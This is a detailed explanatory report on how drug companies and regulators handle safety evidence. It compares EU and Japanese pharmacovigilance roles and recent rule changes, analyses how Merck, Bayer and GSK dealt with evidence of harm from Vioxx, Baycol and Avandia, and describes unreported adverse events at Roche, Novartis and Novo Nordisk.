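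The two posts differ most in what happens if nobody acts. An uncertified batch stays in the warehouse, so the manufacturing officer can wait for a missing test result without having to persuade anyone. But a medicine under suspicion stays on sale by default, and the safety officer has to convince colleagues that the evidence is already strong enough to act on.

A similar veto for the safety officer would shift the burden of delay onto the company, giving it a reason to settle doubts quickly. But it would rely heavily on one person's judgement. A company can usually replace a rejected batch with the next one, while patients who depend on a drug may have no substitute. Whether a batch passed its tests is also a much clearer question than whether twenty poorly documented cases of jaundice outweigh a drug's pain relief. And the company might deliberately appoint someone who would never use the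 veto.

Even the batch veto can cause trouble, because supply depends on one person being available. *What triggers the recent Changes in EU GMP?* reports that an update of the rules on medicinal gases may take the qualified person's availability into account, for example by allowing remote or retrospective certification. Retrospective certification would come after release, so the qualified person could not veto those batches.

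### Japan's two-step decision

In Japan, the safety manager proposes measures, and the pharmaceutical officer decides on them but must respect the manager's opinion. A 2004 health ministry ordinance requires both to document their work. The manager must review incoming information without delay, record the result and send any proposal to the officer in writing. The manager may propose a recall, a halt to sales, the disposal of stock or a message to doctors.

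The pharmaceutical officer must record an evaluation of the proposal and the decision. Whoever carries out the measure gets written instructions and reports back in writing. The officer then checks the result and decides whether further action is needed. The company normally has to keep these records for five years after it stops using them, or for ten years for products of biological origin and thirty for a special class of these products.

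For the joint-pain drug, an inspector could compare the draft in which a safety manager proposed halting sales with the decision to change only the leaflet. The inspector could also see who made the decision and how long it took. EU companies must also be able to trace how they investigated a safety concern and when they made their decisions. But Article 104 and Module I don't require the qualified person to put a dissenting proposal in writing, so a disagreement settled in a meeting may be much harder to reconstruct.

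The ordinance also lets a company specify in advance, in its written procedures, that the safety manager will decide on certain measures in place of the pharmaceutical officer. This could give the manager real power to act alone. For example, the company could let the manager halt sales whenever two patients die of liver failure within a month. It would be agreeing to this before it knew which drug was in trouble or how much money was at stake. But the company chooses which measures to delegate, and it could limit them to routine letters.

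The pharmaceutical officer's background affects how separate safety is from development. *Regulatory Science Required for Supervisor-General at Pharmaceutical Company* (Uebayashi, 2021) calls this officer the "Supervisor-General". The officer must be a pharmacist or have a pharmaceutical education, and needs at least three years' experience in regulatory affairs, development, quality assurance or safety management. Someone who has spent a whole career developing drugs can therefore make the final decision on a warning, provided they also understand the safety work.

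The law of May 2025, which adds the safety manager's post to Japan's main drug statute, will let the health minister order companies to replace the people in this chain. According to the slides from Osaka Prefecture, the power covers safety managers, quality managers, pharmaceutical officers and responsible directors. The minister will be able to order a director's replacement if the director has caused a breach of drug law that could seriously affect people's lives or health. Other parts of the law took effect on 20 November 2025 and 1 May 2026. The slides, dated February 2026, give only the two-year deadline for this part, so the power has to be in force by May 2027.

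Article 104 contains no similar power over the EU's qualified persons. It requires the company to tell the authorities who the person is, which is of limited help if that person is incompetent or too compliant. An authority can still act against the company.

### Employment, outsourcing and liability

The qualified person usually works for the company whose conduct he or she may have to challenge. The company assesses the candidate's qualifications, writes the job description, provides training and decides where the post sits in the hierarchy. Regulators can examine the job description and the organization chart, but they have a much harder time finding out whether the company denied a promotion to the last qualified person who insisted on a warning.

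A company may also hire its qualified person from outside, and one person may serve several companies if they can meet all their obligations to each. For a small firm with two products, this may be the only way to get someone experienced. An outsider with several clients depends less on any one of them and does not need a promotion, but a client can decline to renew a contract more easily than it can dismiss an employee. An outsider is also less likely to hear about doubts that staff share informally, such as a trial team's doubts about its own explanation for two abnormal liver tests.

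*Pharmacovigilance Legislation* (Dollen, 2013) describes accountability for the system as shared between the company and the qualified person, but Module I places ultimate responsibility on the company, even if it has contracted out the work, including the qualified person's role. The directive likewise requires member states to penalise companies that fail in their safety duties, and does not mention penalties for the qualified person. National law therefore determines whether the qualified person can also be fined or prosecuted.

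Personal liability could strengthen the qualified person's position. Someone who is legally answerable for a report's accuracy has a good reason to refuse to send a misleading one, and colleagues will find that reason hard to dispute. But making the qualified person liable for the company's decisions, which they do not control, would let an executive reject a warning and leave the qualified person to answer for the harm. It would also deter sensible candidates from taking the job.

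### New rules on contractors and audits

Many companies contract out parts of their safety work, so the qualified person may be responsible for a system partly run by other firms. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2025) tightened the rules for these arrangements. A few provisions, mainly on monitoring EudraVigilance, applied from August 2025, and the rest from 12 February 2026.

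Contracts must now describe each party's role, the exchange of safety data and the arrangements for audits and inspections. The contractor must agree to audits by or on behalf of the company and to inspections by the authorities. It needs the company's written consent to pass work to another firm, and the same terms then apply. Without such terms, a report of jaundice could pass through a call centre and a data-entry firm that had not agreed to let anyone check their work.

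Regulators can now inspect a contractor despite a gap in its contract. *Euro Roundup* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the European Medicines Agency and the national agencies have updated their 2014 inspection guidance to reflect this. They may also inspect remotely, for example when an important site is outside the EU. The law firm Sidley, in *Adapting to Change Key Compliance Risks Under the Revised EU Pharmacovigilance Rules*, says it is somewhat unclear which firms count as subcontractors and whether a company must audit all of them directly. It expects that some subcontractors may resist audits.

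Companies must also plan their own audits to cover all safety activities over a defined period. Auditors must not be directly involved in the work they examine or responsible for it. The audits give the qualified person a check on parts of the system that he or she rarely sees, and they also ensure that someone else reviews the qualified person's own work.

Regulators can require a company to study a drug's safety after approval by observing patients in ordinary care. The company must now enter the plan for such a study in the European Medicines Agency's register before it starts collecting data, and add a summary of the final report within a month of finishing the report. Because the register shows that the study exists, the company will find it harder to withhold an unwelcome result. The requirement does not cover every analysis a company might run privately on its own data.

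The new rules reduce what an inspector can see in one respect. The master file used to record every departure from the company's safety procedures until the company had resolved it, but now it needs to record only major or critical ones. The Commission wanted to spare companies and authorities unnecessary paperwork, and a serious lapse can be hard to spot in a file full of trivial ones. But someone in the company has to decide which lapses are major, and a series of late reports that each look minor may never appear in the file.

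In February 2026, the European Medicines Agency posted a notice on its web page *Good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* that it will revise its guidance to match the new regulation. In a presentation for the agency, Bahri scheduled the revised Module I for the second quarter of 2026 and saw no need for public consultation. This suggests that the revision will make no major change to the qualified person's powers. The regulation also keeps the 2012 wording on "sufficient authority".

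## What happened when companies found risks in drugs they were selling?

Merck found evidence of serious harm from its painkiller Vioxx while it was selling the drug, as did Bayer with the cholesterol drug Baycol and GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) with Avandia, a treatment for type 2 diabetes. Lawsuits and a US Senate inquiry later made many internal documents public, so outsiders can compare what employees wrote to one another with what the companies told regulators and doctors. But lawyers choose exhibits to win cases, and few people sue over a warning that came in time, so these records probably make the industry look worse than it is.

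### The heart attacks in VIGOR

Older painkillers such as naproxen can damage the stomach and gut. Merck's VIGOR trial, published in 2000, tested whether rofecoxib, the drug in Vioxx, was gentler. It compared 50 mg of rofecoxib a day with naproxen in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. According to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, a review of rofecoxib's drug class, the two drugs worked equally well against arthritis, and serious gut damage was about half as common with rofecoxib as with naproxen.

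The people on rofecoxib had four to five times as many heart attacks. *NSAID Use Selectively Increases the Risk of Non-Fatal Myocardial Infarction* notes that the excess heart attacks were non-fatal, and that their importance was uncertain because there were few cases.

The VIGOR paper suggested that naproxen had protected the heart, as aspirin does, by making blood less likely to clot. This was plausible, but the trial had no placebo group, so its results could not show whether naproxen prevented heart attacks or rofecoxib caused them. Patients taking rofecoxib had five times as many heart attacks as those taking naproxen. If rofecoxib had no effect on the heart, naproxen must have prevented four out of every five heart attacks, which would make it far more protective than aspirin. If naproxen's benefit was smaller, either rofecoxib or chance had to account for the rest of the difference.

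*Reporting bias in medical research* describes a 2002 reanalysis that included unpublished VIGOR data from FDA reports and found a statistically significant increase in serious clotting events. Researchers who later pooled the rofecoxib trials calculated that the risk was detectable by the end of 2000, when the relative risk of a cardiovascular event was already 2.30 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.22 to 4.33). They had the advantage of knowing which harm to look for, but Merck had the same clue from VIGOR in 2000, along with the results of its own trials.

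Merck withdrew Vioxx (rofecoxib) in September 2004 because of the APPROVe trial, which tested whether 25 mg a day prevented growths in the bowel. *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* reports that among 2,586 patients, 46 had a clotting event on Vioxx and 26 on placebo. Because the comparison group took a placebo, the difference could not be explained by naproxen protecting the heart.

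### Deaths in the Alzheimer's trials

Long before APPROVe ended, Merck was running other placebo-controlled trials of rofecoxib. They tested whether the drug could slow Alzheimer's disease in 692 patients and whether it could prevent the disease in 1,457 older people with mild memory or thinking problems. In *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease*, Psaty and Kronmal (2008) used court documents to reconstruct what Merck knew about deaths in these trials. Kronmal had been a paid expert for people suing Merck, but the article uses only public records.

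On 8 April 2001 a Merck statistician wrote an internal memo summarising the deaths in two trials. In July the company sent the FDA a safety report on the same trials with different totals.

| | Deaths on rofecoxib | Deaths on placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Internal memo, April 2001 | 34 of 1,069 | 12 of 1,078 |
| Report to the FDA, July 2001 | 29 of 1,067 | 17 of 1,075 |

Both rows add up to 46 deaths, but they cannot be the same 46, because a patient's assigned group never changes. The memo and the July report counted deaths differently. The memo used an intention-to-treat analysis, which counts deaths among everyone assigned to a drug, even those who stopped taking it. For the prevention trial, the July report apparently counted only deaths during treatment or within 14 days of its end. This reduced the rofecoxib deaths from 21 to 15 and left the placebo deaths at nine. For the treatment trial,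 the report extended the count to three months after the trial's end, which added one death on rofecoxib and five on placebo.

These choices made a large statistical difference. By a simple test of proportions, if rofecoxib had no effect on deaths, a gap as large as the memo's would arise by chance in about 1 in 1,000 trials. A gap as large as the July report's would arise in about 70 in 1,000, which is not significant by the usual standard. The memo's own analysis, which adjusted for age and sex, put the death rate on rofecoxib at about three times the placebo rate, with a confidence interval from 1.55 to 5.77.

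Even the milder figures worried the FDA. On 5 December 2001 it asked Merck whether the trials' safety monitoring board knew about the excess deaths and whether continuing the prevention trial was ethical. Merck replied that the differences were small and "most consistent with chance fluctuations". The prevention trial had no monitoring board. Merck had not told the ethics committees at the trial sites about the deaths, because its research division did not believe it had identified a safety issue. The company also wanted to keep the people running the trial unaware of who was taking which drug, which is normally good practice.

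The trials' own plan called for intention-to-treat analysis of safety, though Merck could defend counting only deaths during treatment. If a drug does harm only while people take it, including deaths long after they stop can hide the effect, and Psaty and Kronmal accept that Merck's method may then be more sensitive. But it is hard to see how Merck could still attribute the deaths to chance in December. For a meeting on 6 November, employees had circulated slides that pooled these two trials with a third. The slides showed 2.56 times the risk of death on rofecoxib (p = 0.001), or 2.43 times when counting only deaths during treatment.

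The prevention trial ran for about two more years, during which 20 more people died on rofecoxib and 12 on placebo. Merck sent the FDA the intention-to-treat figures in 2003, without detailed analysis. When Kronmal analysed the complete data from both trials, he counted 57 deaths on rofecoxib, 21 of them from heart disease, and 29 on placebo, 6 of them from heart disease. The published articles gave the numbers of deaths but no statistical tests of them, and described the drug as "well tolerated". Merck employed eight of the eleven people who wrote the article on the prevention trial.

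An article with an outside author could still depend on the company's account of a trial. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* quotes Jeffrey Lisse, the first author of an article on another Vioxx trial, as saying that Merck designed, paid for and ran the trial and wrote the first draft. The article left out some of the deaths. Lisse said he had relied on the heart data that Merck gave him.

### Baycol and muscle breakdown

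Bayer launched Baycol (cerivastatin) in the United States in February 1998. It was a statin, one of the standard drugs for lowering cholesterol, and five other statins were already on sale. The highest dose the FDA initially approved lowered cholesterol about as much as the lowest dose of a rival, atorvastatin, so Bayer had a commercial reason to seek approval for higher doses.

The fullest account of what followed is *Potential for Conflict of Interest*, a 2004 review by Psaty, Furberg and colleagues, based on exhibits from a trial in Texas. All four authors had been paid experts for people suing Bayer. They acknowledge that the exhibits may give an incomplete picture and that they had no details of the FDA's deliberations.

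Within about 100 days of launching Baycol, Bayer had seven reports of rhabdomyolysis or closely related muscle damage. In rhabdomyolysis, muscle breaks down and releases its contents into the blood, which can destroy the kidneys. Six of the patients were American, and five of those six also took gemfibrozil, another drug for blood fats. Only about 1.5 per cent of Baycol users took both drugs. If gemfibrozil made no difference, the probability that exactly five of six cases would involve it is 6 × 0.015^5 × 0.985, or about 1 in 220 million. Doctors may have been quicker to report such cases because gemfibrozil had already caused muscle damage in combination with an older statin, but no plausible reporting habit could account for odds this low.

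A three-day experiment could have tested whether gemfibrozil raised the level of Baycol in the blood. Bayer's committee on adverse events recommended such a study in December 1999, and its April 2001 minutes record that gemfibrozil raised a person's exposure to Baycol two- to sevenfold. Bayer never published the results. Independent researchers later ran a similar experiment on ten people and found that a 0.3 mg dose of Baycol taken with gemfibrozil acted on average like 1.7 mg, more than twice the highest dose ever approved.

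Bayer added rhabdomyolysis to cerivastatin's label in July 1998, strengthened the wording on gemfibrozil in May 1999, and told doctors in December 1999 not to prescribe the two drugs together. The last step came more than 18 months after the first cluster of reports and had little visible effect. The two drugs were used together in 63 per cent of confirmed rhabdomyolysis cases in the six months before September 1999, and in 62 per cent from March to July 2000.

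Baycol was also dangerous on its own. In July 1999 a trial of 1.6 mg a day found signs of severe muscle damage in the blood of about 12 per cent of patients, some of whom had symptoms. Company scientists concluded that testing this dose in a broad population was unacceptable. On 2 August a company committee decided not to publish the results because of the high rate of muscle damage, according to the minutes. Seven weeks later Bayer asked the FDA to approve a dose of 0.8 mg.

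Bayer's scientists then compared Baycol with atorvastatin, using the FDA's database of suspected reactions. They also had prescription figures for both drugs, a measure of use that such databases lack. In March 2000 they reported that Baycol taken alone "substantially elevates risk" compared with other statins. In an analysis of cases up to May, Baycol's reporting rate was 20 times atorvastatin's, with a confidence interval from 11 to 38. Psaty and colleagues found no sign in the public documents that Bayer gave this analysis to regulators, doctors or patients. The FDA approved the 0.8 mg dose of Baycol in July 2000.

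Bayer started another study, based on insurance-type records. But it looked for muscle disease in general, did not verify cases of rhabdomyolysis or identify deaths, and was too small to distinguish between the statins. Cerivastatin stayed on sale until 8 August 2001. *Withdrawal of cerivastatin from the world market* (Furberg and Pitt, 2001) attributes 52 deaths to the drug. FDA scientists counted 31 deaths in the United States, 12 of them involving gemfibrozil, according to *Data Mining of the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System and Animal Experiments*. The reported death rate was 16 to 86 times that of other statins.

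In its defence, Bayer submitted an article by Brian Strom of the University of Pennsylvania to the journal that had published the critical review. According to Science News' *Dangerous Practices*, Strom argued that doctors' reports are too patchy for reliable comparisons between drugs, that finding the true risk took time, and that Bayer acted promptly once rigorous studies had revealed it. He called the case "a clear example of how the system should work", but conceded that asking companies to monitor their own drugs creates a conflict of interest.

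His point about patchy reports is generally sound, but it is weak here. Poor reporting might make a true ratio of 1 look like 2 or 3, but it is very unlikely to produce 20, especially when both drugs reached the market at about the same time. Bayer's scientists had done the comparison 17 months before the withdrawal. Waiting for better evidence also had little benefit for patients, who could have switched to another statin if Bayer had suspended sales as a precaution.

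### Avandia before 2007

GSK's predecessor began selling Avandia (rosiglitazone) in 1999. That year John Buse, a diabetes specialist at the University of North Carolina, warned at conferences and in letters to the FDA that the drug might harm the heart. The Senate Finance Committee's *Staff Report on GlaxoSmithKline and the Diabetes Drug Avandia* (2010), based on more than 250,000 pages of documents, found that the company complained to Buse's superiors and threatened a lawsuit. Tachi Yamada, the head of research, made the complaint by phone. He denied wanting to intimidate Buse and said he was trying to find out whether Buse was raising a legitimate concern or working for a competitor.

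Yamada also phoned the University of Pennsylvania about two doctors who planned to publish a case of liver failure in a patient on Avandia. Both doctors now think the drug probably does not damage the liver, so the company may have been right about the science. But the doctors said its calls had discouraged them in their work. A doctor who expects such a call may not report the next case, which the drug may have caused.

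In 2000 European regulators asked for a long-term trial, which became RECORD, of Avandia's effects on the heart. Meanwhile GSK pooled the results of trials it already had. Its 2005 analysis of 11,586 patients found that Avandia raised the risk of myocardial ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, by 29 per cent, and a 2006 analysis of 14,237 patients found a 31 per cent increase. The Senate staff call these studies "observational", which slightly understates the strength of their evidence, because the patients came from randomised trials even though GSK combined the results afterwards.

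GSK's plans for new trials are an example of launch pressure. Takeda, which sold the competing drug Actos, was about to release trial results that might show a benefit for the heart. A GSK slide presentation from about 2004 described the challenge as keeping market share and estimated how a new trial would affect sales. In June 2005 an employee wrote that there was "a great deal of EU commercial push" to start one that year. Commercial motives can determine which question a trial is designed to answer, though they do not make its results wrong. A company looking for proof that its drug beats a competitor's may not design a trial that is good at detecting harm.

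### Nissen's analysis and GSK's reply

In 2007 Steven Nissen, a cardiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, pooled 42 trials of Avandia. He had asked GSK for data on individual patients, but the company would share them only if its own statistician did the analysis, so he worked from summaries. *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes* reports his main result, that the odds of a heart attack were about 43 per cent higher on Avandia (odds ratio 1.43, confidence interval 1.03 to 1.98), although the data were also compatible with an increase of only 3 per cent.

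On 3 May, before the paper was published, a GSK consultant who was reviewing it in confidence for the *New England Journal of Medicine* faxed it to a GSK executive. A company statistician found "no statistical reason for disregarding the findings as presented". Moncef Slaoui, by then the head of research, wrote to colleagues that Nissen, the FDA and GSK had all found increases of 30 to 43 per cent in ischaemic events. Colin Dollery, a senior adviser, wrote that the company could not undermine the numbers but might be able to explain them.

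When the paper came out on 21 May, GSK said it strongly disagreed with the conclusions because they rested on incomplete evidence and a method with significant limitations. It pointed to the RECORD trial as better evidence. Within days it decided to publish the trial's interim results, before hearing from the independent committee that oversaw the trial. While preparing the article, one of its authors asked colleagues what would stop Nissen from adding RECORD's heart attacks to his analysis and strengthening his case. The journal's editors told the authors that their data were compatible with Nissen's. In the published article, they wrote that the data were insufficient to settle the question.

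In *GlaxoSmithKline responds to US Senate Committee on Finance report on Avandia*, GSK rejects the charge of concealment. It says the Senate staff ignored the final results of RECORD and other large trials and left out many of GSK's exchanges with the FDA. It denies trying to silence critics and says it was correcting inaccurate statements. In its first reply to the Senate report, GSK cited seven large trials since 2007 and a pooled analysis of 164 trials, none of which found a significant link with heart attacks. GSK had also made its own pooled analysis public on its website by the time the journal's editors wrote to the RECORD authors in June 2007.

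GSK and the Senate staff also disagree about whether RECORD was large enough. Internal documents from 2005 show that patients were having the trial's main outcome at a rate of about 3.5 per cent a year, while the plan had assumed 11 per cent. GSK says the trial was still large enough to test its main hypothesis, which concerned deaths and hospital stays from cardiovascular causes combined. The final results support both sides. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates in the two groups, was 0.99 for the combined outcome (interval 0.85 to 1.16), so the trial was informative about overall cardiovascular risk. For heart attacks alone, the ratio was 1.14 (interval 0.80 to 1.63), which left Nissen's question unresolved.

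Regulators had to act on this uncertain evidence. At a meeting in July 2007, FDA scientists estimated that Avandia had caused about 83,000 excess heart attacks. *Thiazolidinediones* reports that the agency's advisers voted 20 to 3 that the evidence indicated an increased risk. But they also voted 22 to 1 to keep the drug available. The FDA added a prominent warning that year. In 2010 it severely restricted Avandia, and Europe took the drug off the market.

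### The 2012 settlement

In 2012 GSK agreed to plead guilty to failing to report certain Avandia data to the FDA and to pay a $242.6 million fine for it, according to the Justice Department's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty and Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Fraud Allegations*. The government alleged that between 2001 and 2007 the company left data from some studies out of its safety reports, including two studies done in response to European concerns about Avandia's effects on the heart. The plea was part of a $3 billion settlement of a range of charges, most of them about other drugs.

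GSK also paid $657 million over claims that it had misled doctors about Avandia's safety, for instance by suggesting that the drug benefited the heart. It did not admit these claims, and no court ruled on them. The guilty plea does not establish that Avandia caused heart attacks, because a company must report relevant data whether or not they show harm.

### How the alarm faded

The FDA asked the Duke Clinical Research Institute to re-examine the RECORD trial independently. Duke confirmed the original findings, according to *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada*. In November 2013 the FDA decided to lift most of its restrictions. The American College of Cardiology's *FDA Relaxes Prescription, Use Restrictions for Avandia* (2013) quotes the agency's statement that the new data "do not confirm the signal" from 2007. The FDA then removed the remaining special safety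 programme (FDA, 2015).

Nissen's estimate was sensitive to the choice of statistical method because heart attacks were rare in the trials he pooled. *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events* describes a larger set of 54 Avandia trials that the FDA considered in 2010. In 15 of them, no patient had a major cardiovascular event, and in another 21 trials, only one group had any. An odds ratio compares two groups, so when one has no events, the analyst must use a special method, add a small artificial number, or leave the trial out, and each choice gives a somewhat different answer. *Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk* reports that under some alternative methods the increase in heart attacks was no longer statistically significant.

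In two-thirds of the same 54 trials, more patients dropped out of the comparison group than out of the Avandia group. If researchers stop following patients who drop out, they have less time to observe heart attacks in the comparison group, and Avandia can look more dangerous than it is.

Some researchers still thought the danger was real. When Friedrich and colleagues reanalysed the trials with several methods in *Rosiglitazone*, Sonal Singh and Yoon Loke replied that the increase in heart attacks was similar with every method. This is compatible with the loss of statistical significance, since an estimate can stay near 1.4 while its interval widens to include 1. The agreement between Nissen, the FDA and GSK that had impressed Slaoui was also weaker confirmation than it seemed, because all three used much the same trials.

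When the data are poor, a large effect is easier to trust than a small one. If a flaw had inflated both the Baycol and Avandia ratios by a third, Baycol's true ratio would be 15 instead of 20, which is still alarming, but Avandia's would be about 1.07 instead of 1.43, which might mean no real increase in risk. Yet a small increase in a common illness can harm more people than a large increase in a rare one, which is how FDA scientists arrived at an estimate of 83,000 heart attacks from Avandia. A regulator that ignored every small ratio would miss some of the most damaging drugs.

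### The cost of a false alarm

By 2012 only 2,400 people in the United States were using Avandia, a drug that had earned nearly $3.4 billion worldwide in 2006. Lifting the restrictions did little to revive its use. Close doubted in *FDA Removes Restrictions on Avandia, But is it Too Little Too Late?* that many doctors would prescribe it after years of bad publicity, and AJMC's *FDA Lifts Avandia Restrictions but Most Find Action Moot* expressed a similar view. GSK lost sales, and some patients who had done well on the drug had to change treatment, although Actos, from the same class, was still available to many of them.

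Patients would lose much more if the suspected drug had no good substitute. Some would go untreated, and others might stop taking the drug abruptly after reading a headline. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody files an adverse reaction report for a medicine the patient didn't take. Frequent false alarms could also lead doctors to ignore true ones.

However, RECORD confirmed that Avandia increases the risk of heart failure, whereas the FDA's decision concerned heart attacks. *Worst Pills, Best Pills*, a guide from the consumer group Public Citizen, opposed the decision and noted that GSK had not persuaded European regulators that the benefits outweighed the risks for any group of patients. *Rosiglitazone-containing Diabetes Medicines* (2013), a copy of the FDA's notice, states the agency's finding narrowly: the data showed no increased risk of heart attack compared with two standard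 diabetes drugs.

The later evidence does not justify GSK's conduct in 2007 either. GSK's own statistician could find no reason then to dismiss Nissen's result, and its head of research knew that the company's analysis also showed a possible risk. GSK could have told doctors that three analyses showed a possible risk, that the data were limited, and that the RECORD trial might settle the question. That statement would have been accurate in 2007 and still accurate after 2013.

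### Would separate departments have changed the outcome?

The published records show research leaders defending their company's drug, but they contain no example of a sales manager ordering a safety scientist to change a conclusion. Such an order might not have been written down. The answers in the last two rows of the table are judgements about what would probably have happened.

| | Vioxx | Baycol | Avandia |
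|---|---|---|---|
| Who held the data? | Merck | Bayer; the FDA also had reports of suspected reactions | GSK; summaries of many trials were public |
| Who interpreted them? | Merck's research division | Bayer's scientists and internal committees | GSK's statisticians and research leaders, later Nissen and the FDA |
| Who could act? | Merck and the FDA; ethics committees could have stopped the Alzheimer's trial | Bayer and the FDA | GSK and regulators |
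| Would separation from sales have helped? | Probably little by itself | Possibly, but the records do not show who blocked publication | Partly, by reducing commercial influence on trials |
| Would separation from development have helped? | Probably, if the separate team had seen the April 2001 memo | Only if the scientists could also report outside the company | Probably with missing data; it might not have prevented the false alarm |

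At Merck, the research division ran the Alzheimer's trials and also decided that the deaths were not a safety issue. Moving safety staff away from sales would not have changed who made that decision. Psaty and Kronmal believe that an independent monitoring board would have stopped the prevention trial early. Such a board sees which patients received which drug and has no product to defend. But a statistician at Merck was the first to find the excess deaths, so a separate safety team without access to that work could have done worse than Merck did.

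The Baycol documents suggest a different weakness. Company scientists needed a way to get their warning to the FDA before the agency approved the stronger dose. They recognised the danger and described it plainly in March 2000, so they did not need more distance from development to reach the right conclusion. Psaty and colleagues blame both economic considerations and the "emotional investment" of people who develop a drug. They do not say which departments sat on the committee that withheld the 1.6 mg trial, so either commercial managers or developers may have dominated it.

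Yamada and Slaoui each headed research at GSK, a job that combined science with protecting the product. Yamada called a critic's university, and Slaoui asked colleagues how to reinforce the value of a more favourable study. Separating safety staff from sales would not have removed this conflict if the safety staff reported to either man. Keeping commercial staff out of trial design might still have produced better and earlier evidence about heart attacks.

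The US government's remedy for GSK was mainly about pay. Under a five-year agreement, the company had to stop rewarding its sales force for meeting territory sales goals. It also had to be able to reclaim bonuses from executives if they or their subordinates committed significant misconduct. Unlike a rule about departments alone, these terms could apply to a head of research as well as a head of sales. But they depend on someone discovering the misconduct, and at GSK discovering it took outside researchers, whistleblowers and years of investigation.

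## Why do some safety reports never reach the safety department?

Scientists at Merck, Bayer and GSK had evidence of harm and argued about what it meant, but many reports never reach a company's safety staff. The first person in a company to hear that a patient has died may be a sales representative, a call-centre worker or a clerk who arranges insurance. If that person doesn't forward the news, the safety staff can't assess it, however independent they are. Doctors and patients don't report most reactions, so a company that mislays reports loses part of an already small sample.

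### An insurance programme that recorded deaths

Genentech, the American subsidiary of the Swiss company Roche, ran a programme called Access Solutions that helped patients and doctors in the United States with insurance cover and funding for its drugs. Several contractors did part of the work. The programme recorded every death among its patients, whatever the cause, because it managed insurance payments and shipments of medicine, not because it was looking for side effects.

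When British inspectors made a routine visit to Roche's UK headquarters in early 2012, the company identified some 80,000 reports from the programme that nobody had evaluated as possible adverse reactions. Of these, 15,161 were reports of deaths, and nobody knew whether the disease or the medicine was responsible (European Medicines Agency, 2012). The reports were missing from Roche's global safety database (Wise, 2012, *European drug agency criticises Roche for failing to report adverse reactions*). Roche's qualified person could therefore have had full access to that database, as EU guidance recommends, without seeing any of these reports.

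According to *Roche v SOS for Health* (Carr, 2014), a High Court judgment on a later dispute, the inspectors found that Genentech and one of its contractors, a unit of the distributor McKesson, had received reports of adverse events and failed to pass them on. The inspectors made three "critical" findings, meaning failings that harm patients, may endanger public health or seriously break the rules. In 2013 Genentech discovered about 1.2 million more records from the programme that might contain safety data.

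The figure of 80,000 reports overstates the number of hidden side effects. Roche soon gave a lower number, which the authorities still had to verify, and some cases may have reached regulators through the patients' own doctors. Genentech makes cancer drugs, so many patients would be expected to die from the disease itself. When the European Medicines Agency reviewed the additional data in 2013, it found no important new safety concerns. *Infringement procedure against Roche*, the agency's 2016 update, gives the same result for the data Roche had supplied since then. This is reassuring about these particular drugs, but Roche could not have known it before reading the reports.

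In October 2012 the agency opened an infringement procedure covering 19 medicines, the first under an EU regulation that allows fines of up to 5 per cent of a company's annual EU turnover. The European Commission received the agency's report in 2014, sent the case back for more fact-finding in 2015, and received a final report in July 2016. It closed the case on 15 December 2017, according to Pharmaceutical Technology (2017). Roche paid no fine. *European Commission closes infringement procedure against Roche*, the agency's notice, says that the Commission was satisfied with Roche's remedial work and that the company had accepted all the inspection findings.

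### What Novartis's sales staff knew

Japan requires a safety department that is independent of sales, but this did not prevent a similar failure at the Japanese unit of Novartis, another Swiss company. Its employees learned of side effects of two leukaemia drugs, Glivec and Tasigna, through a survey of patients' quality of life and a trial led by outside doctors. In July 2014, Japan's health ministry found that several sales representatives had not told the safety department about side effects of these drugs. It ordered Novartis to make sure that all representatives did so, even when they had not learned of an event through a doctor's voluntary report. Four days later, the ministry sent industry associations a notice about the case and told them to remind their members of the rules.

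Novartis's *Improvement Plan in Response to the Improvement Order* (2014) gives the company's view of the causes. The representatives had been trained but did not understand why every event mattered. Their managers, up to sales director, supervised them poorly, and the company had no effective way to detect unreported events. The problem was worst in cancer medicine. Cancer drugs have many familiar side effects, and representatives may have thought the safety department did not need more reports of them. The new training stressed that known and minor events should be reported too.

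In April 2014 Novartis asked all its roughly 4,500 employees in Japan to look for side effects they had not reported. The following February the health ministry (2015) found that the company had failed to report 3,264 known cases in time, involving 26 prescription medicines. It suspended the company's prescription drug business for 15 days from 5 March. During the suspension Novartis could not ship prescription drugs, except for five that had no substitute, but its safety work continued. The Japan Times' *Novartis Japan unit faces business suspension order* (2015) calls this the first such penalty in Japan for failing to report serious side effects promptly. The order does not give the number of cases that sales staff had not passed on. The penalty did not require changes to the package inserts, according to Pharma Japan's *MHLW Won't Order Novartis to Revise Package Inserts over Delayed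 ADR Reports* (2015).

The independence rule kept sales managers out of the judgement about harm, but the safety department still relied on them for information. At Novartis, the sales directors also held the legal post responsible for carrying out safety work in their own divisions. A representative who heard about a side effect in a clinic might tell a sales manager and record it in a sales database. A safety physician with a different manager and a different database would never learn of it. Separating the departments means that every report that starts with a sales visit has to be passed from one to the other.

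That does not show that the independence rule caused the failure. Novartis did not list separation among its reasons, and the law still required the company to collect and report the information that the ministry penalised it for failing to collect and report. Similar failures happen in the United States, which has no independence rule. The FDA's *Novo Nordisk Inc* (2026), a warning letter to the American unit of the Danish drug company, describes a doctor who told a company representative that a depressed patient taking semaglutide had died by suicide. The company recorded no attempt to find out more, and it had not submitted the case to the FDA when the agency sent the letter in March.

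### Reports that staff reject or lose

A company can also reject a report after someone has forwarded it. Novo Nordisk's written procedure let staff and contractors reject a case if the person reporting it believed that the drug had not caused the event. One patient on liraglutide had a disabling stroke and said the drug had not caused it, so the company rejected the case. US rules require companies to report such events whether or not anyone thinks the drug caused them. The company found in its analysis that the procedure fitted the rules in other countries but not those in the US.

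Japan's health ministry reported in a December 2013 notice, *Good Vigilance Practice Ordinance to be complied by Marketing Authorization Holders*, that some companies had relied entirely on the reporting doctor's opinion of whether a reaction was serious and had failed to submit reactions that met the legal test. Suppose the doctor in Lisbon calls the jaundice "not serious" because the patient recovered fully after two nights in hospital. The hospital stay alone makes it legally serious. The ministry told companies to judge seriousness themselves, taking account of the patient's symptoms, other illnesses and outcome.

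According to the same notice, some companies had hired contractors to process their reports. When the contractors upgraded their systems, the new programs mishandled some cases, which never reached the authorities. Other companies received information from foreign partners that was too late or too incomplete to act on.

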